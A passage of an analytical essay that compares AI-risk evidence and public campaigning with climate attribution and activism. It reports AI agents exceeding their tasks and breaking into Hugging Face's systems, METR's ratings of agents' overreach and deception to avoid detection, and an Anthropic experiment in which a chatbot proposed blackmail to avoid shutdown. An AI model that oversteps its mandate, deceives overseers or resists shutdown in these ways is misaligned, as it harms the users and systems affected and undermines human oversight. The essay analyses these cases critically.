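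Remote work might explain the same pattern. Many of the jobs AI can help with are desk jobs that people can do from home. Beginners learn partly by sitting near someone experienced, so a firm whose staff rarely come in may prefer to hire people who already know the work. That would hurt young workers but not older ones, in mostly the same jobs, even without ChatGPT.

Researchers can tell whether AI or remote work better explains a fall in young workers' employment only by looking at jobs that have one feature without the other: jobs exposed to AI that can't be done remotely, and remote jobs not exposed to AI. Suppose employment of young workers fell by 12% in jobs with both features, by 10% in remote jobs not exposed to AI, and by 2% in exposed jobs that people have to do in person. Remote work would then be the better explanation, whereas AI would be if the last two figures were swapped.

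The Stanford economists reported that the gap wasn't confined to jobs suited to remote work, which suggests that remote work doesn't fully explain it. Remote work may still explain part of the gap, as may higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom. Climate researchers can check an observed trend against models based on the physics of greenhouse gases, but economists have no equally trusted model of what the labour market would look like without AI.

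Job losses are also weakly connected to catastrophe. Even a perfect estimate of them would mainly show that AI can do some of the work of junior staff, which is relevant to how capable the systems are but not to whether anyone can control them.

### The nearest thing to a probability ratio

People also fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers can ask how much more likely someone is to succeed with AI than without it, a question much like the one behind a heatwave study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with a randomised trial.

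The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus. The trial used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

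Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two percentages is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This has the same form as a probability ratio for a heatwave, with access to AI in place of warming. It is better in one respect, because the case without AI was observed in real people in a laboratory instead of simulated on a computer.

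The difference was not statistically significant, but like the range for Ethiopia's drought, the result is closer to inconclusive than to evidence of no effect. The interval runs from people with AI being about a quarter as likely to succeed as people without it to being more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

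Other results weakly suggest that AI helped. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the researchers devised the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is only suggestive. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

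We can't infer much about later models from the trial. Most of the models in it dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Researchers can use the global temperature to estimate a heatwave's odds in another year, but they have no comparable measurement for AI. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute, because leading models already beat experts on some biology benchmarks without making novices much better at laboratory work. Researchers can't calculate next year's success rate from next year's scores, so they have to repeat the trial.

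The study also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and those steps would have made success even rarer. But they were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and someone more skilled might get more out of the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. It doesn't prove a company's claim that its newest model is safe or a campaigner's claim that a chatbot will let anyone make a virus.

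### What an attribution body would need

World Weather Attribution works largely from weather records and climate models that no oil company controls. A similar body for AI would have to get much of its evidence from the companies it was investigating.

The body would first need to define an event. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates agents' misbehaviour on scales of overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user wanted) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). These scales suit the July intrusion but not Adam Raine's death or a fall in hiring, so the body would need separate definitions for those.

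It would also have to decide how to count incidents. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were reading each other's messages, so their misbehaviour wasn't independent. For most purposes, the attack should count as one event, just as a heatwave over 50 towns counts as one heatwave.

Existing collections of incidents differ in what they count and where they find it:

| Collection | Where its cases come from | What counts |
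|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions from the public, mostly based on news reports | Alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system |
| OECD's AI incidents monitor | Software that scans the news | Harm, and separately events that could plausibly lead to harm |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | AI companies' internal models and non-public information | Agents deliberately acting against users' intentions |

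The first two cover many kinds of harm, including deaths and discrimination, but they mostly miss what companies don't disclose. METR's report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents with help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Of the three, it is the most relevant to loss of control but the least useful for people like the Raines.

Researchers can't calculate a rate from any of these collections, because they leave out the uneventful cases. A weather station records mild days as well as hot ones, so researchers can work out how unusual a hot day is. If the number of recorded AI incidents doubles in a year, agents may have become worse behaved, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested. To tell these apart, the body would also need logs of ordinary use.

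Investigators would need to run the models to get a counterfactual. Suppose they repeated a test 100 times with impossible tasks and 100 times with possible ones, and agents broke out in 30 of the runs with impossible tasks and three of the runs with possible ones. Impossible tasks would have made a breakout ten times as likely, which would support the "test gone wrong" reading. METR has also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. That would help explain where the behaviour came from, but it requires retraining a model, which is expensive.

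After the July intrusion, nobody outside OpenAI could do even the simpler experiment. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

Independence would be the hardest condition to meet. The three investigators took no payment from OpenAI, spent six days on its premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI agreed the questions with them, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because there was so much to read. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

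The laboratory trial has a milder version of the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence and "NTSB-level access". The NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, doesn't need an airline's permission to do so. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the campaign group Secure AI Now, compares AI with nuclear power and argues that the United States didn't wait for a reactor to melt down before creating a regulator with the power to inspect. Campaigners can demand outside inspection without first proving that the July intrusion was a warning of catastrophe, because even a badly run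 test would be a reason to let someone else inspect the next one.

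## Testing which messages about AI move the public

Campaigners who want outside inspectors in AI companies will probably need voters to demand them. They disagree about what to tell voters. Some want to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, which is what they fear most. Others would begin with jobs and children, as some climate campaigners began with asthma. Researchers have started to test both approaches, though mostly by asking people to react to short messages and headlines.

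### Picking the best and worst of 18 messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI causes human extinction).

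They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person saw a random four of the messages, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this with new sets until they had answered 15 questions. That makes 60 showings per person, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times, and each message appeared about 3,540 times in all. In the simplest form of scoring, researchers subtract the number of times people picked a message as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by its appearances. Here are four invented messages:

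| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,300 | 600 | +0.20 |
| B | 500 | 1,400 | −0.25 |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| D | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |

The method makes people choose between messages, while an ordinary survey lets them rate every message as excellent. Each message appears thousands of times, so chance should move its score by only a few hundredths.

Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children performed most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst, and existential risk ranked last.

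### What last place means

These scores only compare the messages with one another. Respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores average zero however good or bad the messages are. Some messages would have scored below zero even if all 18 would have persuaded people to go to the town hall, and a message about jobs could have come top even if none would have. To find out whether warnings of extinction move anyone, researchers would have to compare people who saw those warnings with people who saw no message.

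An average can also hide a determined minority. A message that leaves most people indifferent and one with many admirers and just as many critics can both average zero, but a campaign looking for activists would want the second. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst across all demographics, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, including themselves.

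Three messages are too few to judge a theme reliably. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled the whole theme's average from zero to below zero. Better-written messages about extinction might have done better, although the researchers found that theme generally mattered more than style.

Weapons of mass destruction ranked above existential risk, perhaps because people already know what such weapons do, so the ranking also doesn't show that people ignore warnings of catastrophe. Jobs ranked first but may not be the best subject for a campaign. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore lead people to take a course without leading them to support the campaign.

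Nobody checked whether any participant later signed a petition. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the paper argues for the strategy that the test supports. Both are reasons for somebody else to repeat the test. But the authors also fear catastrophe, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to come last.

### Three borrowed explanations

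Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people resist talk of extinction. People avoid reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid progress in AI seem unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Psychologists have evidence for these tendencies in other settings, but the message test didn't measure any of them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the tendencies apply to AI.

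The results fit the first two explanations poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and the focus groups kept bringing up the deaths of Adam Raine and another teenager, Sewell Setzer. If reminders of death put people off, those themes should have done worse too. Misjudging exponential growth might make people think uncontrollable AI is a long way off, but it should make mass unemployment seem just as remote.

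Personal reference is a better explanation, since nearly everyone has a job or knows a child. But messages about jobs and children got the strongest response from people aged 65 and over with adult children, most of whom have retired, so people can respond to a danger that isn't to themselves. The psychological research behind this explanation is also largely about memory. It found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves.

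A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues found in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) that American voters and AI experts both rated existential outcomes as much less likely than economic or ethical harms, though more serious if they happened. In October 2026, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, but only 33% that it would cause human extinction. Someone with those beliefs could sensibly choose the message about jobs even if they were willing to think about death.

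The explanation affects what a campaigner should say. If people can't bear to think about extinction, it makes sense to talk about something else. If they find extinction implausible, they may need evidence, such as what the agents did in July 2026.

### Whether catastrophe stories distract from present harm

Some critics think extinction warnings are so effective that they draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the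 *New York Times* so that the stories would differ in content but not in tone.

People then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and how large the impact of each would be. The table shows how ratings differed between people who read about catastrophe and people who read nothing. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

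| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Reading about catastrophe made people take it somewhat more seriously. The only sign of distraction, the −0.42, narrowly missed significance and didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. So the paper's title is slightly stronger than its results, which show no consistent distraction. A commentary on LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and said the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

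That goes too far because the experiments measured only what individuals thought after a few minutes of reading. A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon can't hold hearings on both biased hiring software and loss of control, and a funder can't spend the same money twice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

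These experiments are compatible with the message test, because people can rank a warning of extinction below one about jobs and still become more worried after reading it. Hoes and Gilardi also found that people were much more concerned about immediate harms, which they rated as more likely whatever they had read. In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi measured willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI, which is closer to what campaigners want, but they don't discuss the result in the article.

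### Opinion before and after the July intrusion

Both teams had finished testing before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If people had been ignoring warnings about loss of control mainly because they found them implausible, news of the break-in should have made the warnings somewhat more persuasive.

The best baseline is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of mostly the same Americans, one in February and March and one that ended on 19 July. Nearly all the answers therefore came before the intrusion was widely known. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65.4% to 67.9%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. Opinion about AI can evidently change fast, and here it changed most on something people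 might see near their homes.

The evidence from after the intrusion comes from separate polls. Reuters' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 39% of Americans in September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll had a similar number, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points. The August poll also came after the intrusion, so the rise between the two polls can't measure the intrusion's effect. By September, people had also heard AI companies calling for a slowdown and seen a researcher resign in fear of extinction.

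Support for caution was already high before any of this, as earlier polls from Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* show:

| Date | Source | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Axios | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72% to 8% |
| December 2025 | Fox News | Develop it carefully or rapidly | About 80% to 20% |
| September 2026 | Reuters | Put safety first or stay ahead of other countries | 73% to 23% |
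| September 2026 | Reuters | Slowing down would be good or bad | 55% to 13% |

The questions differ too much to show that support fell, but the results give no sign of a surge. Questions about extinction are even easier to misread. In Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. Three years later, just over half that share told ABC's pollsters that the risk of extinction was high. Plenty of people would say that something could happen without calling it a high risk, so the difference doesn't show a collapse in concern, though a campaigner's opponent could present it as one.

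Worry about jobs has grown more clearly. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Much else happened that year besides the intrusion, and a hacking incident isn't an obvious reason to fear losing a job. In June, before the intrusion, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) had already found that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans feared for jobs in their household.

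Getting people to treat AI as a priority is the harder problem. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Even after a summer of AI incidents, AI was not among American voters' top three priorities in late October 2026, which were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

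None of these polls can isolate the effect of the intrusion. Annenberg could estimate that effect much better by interviewing its panel again and comparing people who had heard about the intrusion with people who hadn't, although the two groups would probably differ in other ways.

### From jobs and children to catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues still want campaigners to keep catastrophe in mind. They hope that worry about jobs and children will push AI up the list of public priorities, that politicians will respond with general rules, and that those rules will also protect people from more capable systems. A suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, company liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this with how separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a lasting political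 agenda called "the environment".

The case for this approach is partly about power. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Leading the Future, a political network backed by AI executives and investors, has raised more than $75 million. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that people worried about AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with groups with their own power. Parents and workers far outnumber people who already fear extinction from AI.

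Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a movement that took up everyone's concerns about AI would eventually drop extinction risk. He told Transformer that AI safety's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and he fears that a clumsy popular movement could ruin both. Trippenbach and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a campaign could stall once it had won age limits on chatbots or a symbolic ban.

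Whether Leicht is right depends on which laws the campaign asks for:

| Measure | Effect on present harm | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks on chatbots | Keep some children away from them | Almost none |
| Retraining for displaced workers | Softens job losses | None |
| Liability for harm | Pays victims and rewards safer design | Some, but no company could pay for a catastrophe |
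| Testing before public release | Could catch dangerous replies to children | Some, if the tests also look for loss of control |
| Outside audits of internal models | Limited | Potentially large |

The measures that most directly address a parent's or worker's complaint do the least to prevent catastrophe. Even testing before release, which sounds general, would have missed most of the agents in the July intrusion, because they ran on a model OpenAI hadn't released. A law written with chatbots and children in mind could easily cover only products the public can use.

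Health campaigners could connect their cause to climate change more easily, because burning less coal both cleans the air and cuts carbon dioxide. Making chatbots safer for teenagers has no such physical link to keeping AI agents within their instructions. AI campaigners would have to push for a law that covers both, and then defend the provisions on agents when a minister offered only age checks.

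There is some evidence that concern about familiar harm can lead to interest in regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after the big extinction warnings of 2023, and rose in late August 2025 when Adam Raine's death was in the news. Searches are a measure of what people do rather than what they say they would do. But people may search for a phrase because it is in the headlines, and Trippenbach and colleagues accept that searches are a limited guide to salience.

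CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that worry about jobs was especially pronounced among Americans who wanted the government to restrict AI. That fits the bridging argument, but the same pattern would appear if people who distrust AI expect the worst from it in every respect. The survey can't show that making people worry about their jobs would lead them to want restrictions, let alone ones that would help prevent a catastrophe.

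AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about 80% of Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. If both figures are 80%, at least 60% of Americans must want both. That gives campaigners a different reason for hope, because they may not need to lead people from one concern to the other. However, people can call something important in a survey without giving anything up, and most called economic growth highly important too.

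An experiment could test whether concern about a particular harm leads people to support particular policies. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about jobs, children, extinction or nothing, then ask how strongly they support age checks, retraining and outside inspection of unreleased models. They should add a message about AI agents breaking into computer systems, which wasn't one of the six themes in the 2025 test. This harm has already happened, most Americans see a high risk of it, and the obvious remedies include inspecting the systems that might cause it. If the jobs message raised support for retraining but not for inspection, campaigners for inspection who used it would be building support for a different policy.

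## Images, witnesses and deadlines in AI campaigns

Besides a well-chosen message, AI campaigners need something to show people, someone to speak, and a reason to act by a certain date. Climate campaigners had polar bears, islanders, schoolchildren and the twelve-year deadline. People who warn about advanced AI have had to find substitutes, mostly before anyone has suffered the harm they fear most.

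### Robots and glowing brains

An editor with a story about a chatbot has nothing obvious to photograph. An Oxford researcher interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* says most journalists rely on stock photo libraries, which tend to offer blue brains, cyborgs and robots.

Better Images of AI, a project that collects alternatives, wants editors to stop using such pictures. Its guide, *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), draws on discussions with more than 100 people from technology, the media, education and other fields. Its list of things to avoid includes descending computer code, white robots, men in suits and versions of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot hand. According to the guide, a robot with a face hides the people who built the system and makes viewers afraid of machines that don't exist. Chubb and Çetin (2022) make a similar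 complaint in *We need better AI imagery for better science communication*.

Unlike the polar bear on its floe, a glowing brain also shows neither a victim nor a threat.

Dihal and Duarte want pictures to show people working with AI, to be specific about the technology, and to leave AI out when the story is about something else. They also want pictures to be honest, showing what the system can do "and nothing more". This is awkward for campaigners because it rules out any picture of a future system. The same rule would have excluded a 1988 drawing of a city flooded by a rising sea.

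Parts of the guide are also out of date. It calls AI technologies "highly specialised" and quotes a journalism professor saying that "the human is always in the loop", but nobody approved the attack when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The point about responsibility still holds, because drawing those agents as a gang of robots would distract people from the company that was testing them.

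The guide records what people who work with images of AI dislike, but it doesn't test how those images affect readers. Climate Outreach's discussion groups were tired of polar bear pictures, yet the polar bear came first in the charity's survey. The robot may likewise be a cliché that still gets people's attention.

### Stories in place of photographs

Some campaigners have turned instead to detailed stories, which can show a chain of causes that a photograph can't. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company month by month as its AI systems take over the work of building better ones. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, people slow down in time to keep control.

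But each added detail makes a story easier to picture and less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole sequence then has about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power). Yet the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people can rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that must be true whenever the detailed one is. Climate scientists' storylines are vivid too, but they start from a storm that happened. A scenario is a good way to explain how people might lose control of AI, but poor evidence that they will.

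Campaigners also pay other people to tell the story. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the British group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration. An episode of the science channel SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. These figures measure only attention. Hank Green of SciShow told the newspaper that he takes a range of views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

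Another YouTuber, Drew Spartz, made a video about an experiment by Anthropic, an AI company, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and then it got 10 million views. He had found the detail in Anthropic's paper, but the experiment used an invented scenario, and someone who saw only the title could easily conclude that an AI had killed somebody. National Geographic's caption on the starving bear had much the same fault.

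### What an insider can say

On 28 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in became public, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

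Climate campaigners rarely had witnesses like these. Employees can see systems that the public can't, and many would lose money from a slowdown, so their worry is harder to dismiss as ignorance or self-interest. But campaigners can read too much into the letter. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, took it as unmistakable proof that many employees are "terrified". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they were concerned about how the technology was advancing but didn't want a pause.

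The copy of the launch-day list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) includes 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total. Nobody can question them as witnesses without knowing who they are. Some of the named signatories run the companies they want restrained. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports their usual reason for not slowing down alone: their company would fall behind its rivals.

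The protest group Stop the AI Race has tried to get round this by asking each company's chief executive to promise to pause if every other major developer credibly does the same. A company that makes this promise gives up nothing unless the others join in. But each company would need a way to check that its rivals had stopped, and the letter says the world doesn't yet have the tools for that.

Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date. Jeffrey Ladish, who appears in a widely watched trailer for a documentary on AI risk, left Anthropic in 2022, before it released its first chatbot to the public. He can describe the company's early culture, and his nonprofit studies how AI might evade control, but he has no inside knowledge of its latest models.

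More importantly, insiders, unlike islanders, haven't been wronged. An islander can say that other people's emissions flooded her kitchen and that those people owe her something. An engineer who warns about his own product is helping to create the danger. His knowledge can persuade people that the danger is real, but it doesn't give him a claim against anyone.

Bereaved parents do have such a claim. In September 2025 Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, told a US Senate subcommittee about the deaths of their sons. The next month, California's governor signed a law that Garcia had supported. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The law doesn't cover agents that break into computer systems.

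Displaced workers are weaker witnesses because they often can't tell whether they lost their jobs to AI. They can still describe what happened at work. Job cuts were among the grievances at a San Francisco march in July 2026, alongside rents, environmental damage and extinction.

### Barbados changes subjects

Nobody in the AI debate has quite the same role as the small island states have in the climate debate, although one of those states, Barbados, has taken a leading part in AI. It hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, the day after the climate summit in Antalya collapsed. allAfrica's *Guterres Laments COP31 Outcome, Urges Climate Justice From Barbados* quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, as saying that the world needed the country's "leadership and moral voice".

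Barbados earned that voice largely on other subjects. At the climate summit its prime minister, Mia Mottley, had called overshoot "a debt of heat borrowed against our children's future", according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 climate conference*. She could call it a debt because other countries' emissions had already warmed the planet. Losing control of AI would endanger Americans as much as Barbadians, so Barbados can't claim to be especially exposed to that risk.

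Poor countries do have a stronger claim about smaller incidents. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A cyberattack by AI agents could therefore do more damage in a country that had no part in building them, and the islands make a similar complaint about emissions.

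But these countries want computing power as well as restraint. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants in Bridgetown wanted an international effort to keep the most powerful models under human control, and shared pools of AI chips for countries that can't afford their own. Both requests are reasonable, but a company facing the demand for human control could offer cheap access to its chatbot instead and count that as a response.

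### Young campaigners and a danger to every age

The best-known youth group on AI began by campaigning against a present harm. In 2020, at age 15, Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice (now Encode) to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk. Voters rejected the measure, though the group was one of many opponents.

Encode has since worked mainly on legislation. It co-sponsored a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The following year he signed a weaker bill that Encode also co-sponsored, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. So Encode has helped change the law without anything like the school strikes.

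Its members can do that without claiming a special stake in the future, a claim that is weaker for AI than for climate. A girl born in 2010 will live through heatwaves that her grandmother won't, but if AI kills everyone in 2032, they die together. The girl loses perhaps 60 more years of life, which matters, but she can't say that her grandmother has escaped the risk she is imposing.

AI's benefits also complicate the claim. If AI speeds up medical research, a long pause might deprive a sick 75-year-old of a treatment that would have saved her, while a healthy teenager could wait. So young people can fairly ask for caution because they have more to lose, but older people aren't simply leaving them to bear the harm. Young people have a more distinctive claim when it comes to children's use of chatbots and the shortage of first jobs, because those harms fall mostly on their own age group.

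### The trouble with naming a year

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people are easy to turn into deadlines, but they change a good deal. In a 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the survey a year later, the date was 2047. Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later. When *AI 2027* came out, he and his co-authors already had central estimates somewhat later than 2027, and in late 2025 he was saying "around 2030".

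It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but the title stays the same. If 2028 begins without a disaster, opponents will quote the title, and few will mention the authors' stated uncertainty. Street campaigners are taking a similar risk. At a November 2026 march in London, described in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, a protester said that AI might race past human level "within as little as one or two years".

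*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), an essay by someone who has spent a career on climate change, compares arguments about when human-level AI will arrive to treating 1.5 °C as a cliff edge. The essayist suspects that AI has no clear point at which it turns from safe to dangerous. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) takes mostly the same view but makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control. Since nobody knows where that point is, campaigners can't use it to set a date either.

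Setting a date for a decision is safer. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be allowed to do. The Bridgetown summit ended little more than five weeks before that deadline. It produced no negotiated agreement, and its hosts had never planned one. Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within the next year, and his envoy said the framework wouldn't be a treaty.

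If governments miss that deadline, it would be their failure rather than a false alarm. But the call also warned that they had to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes", which will make it awkward to repeat the request in 2027.

Campaigners can avoid this by setting a condition instead of a date. A condition can't expire, though it is less urgent. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The newspaper Dawn reports that it drew more than 30,000 signatures, including that of Elon Musk, who then started his own AI company. In October 2025 the institute instead called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had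 signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

### Marching or working from inside

Many people who fear advanced AI have worked inside companies and governments instead of organising the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits that approach with helping to produce an American executive order in 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. But Donald Trump cancelled the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law.

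Felix de Simone of the protest group PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, says climate campaigners learned not to let an industry tell the story of its own dangers. Opponents of a mass movement worry more about losing control of the message. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that an alliance with other critics of AI would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem, such as those who make arguments about data centres' water use. Anton Leicht adds that a popular campaign would tie serious organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters".

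Climate protest offers some support to each side. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 and was unpopular, but researchers at Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, credit it with making home insulation a prominent issue. More moderate groups then made progress on it. Cathy Rogers, who advises Social Change Lab, warns that violence can discredit a whole movement. AI campaigners already face that danger, since someone has thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an OpenAI executive blamed "doomers" for it.

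So far the marches have been small:

| March | People |
|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen |
| London, February 2026 | About 300 at its peak |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Between 200 and about 400 |
| London, November 2026 | Hundreds |

The February figure comes from Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. For July, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) gives about 400, and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives the lower number. The crowds grew before the Hugging Face break-in became public, and turnout at the November march shows no sign of a jump afterwards. By comparison, seven months after Greta Thunberg first sat outside the Swedish parliament, an estimated 300,000 people joined one day of strikes in Germany.

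A founder of Extinction Rebellion also co-founded Pull the Plug, one of the groups behind the February march. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. That demand could unite people who disagree about the risk of extinction without committing them to a particular policy. It also means an assembly might choose age limits for chatbots and do nothing about the most powerful models.

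### Whether a crisis needs a movement

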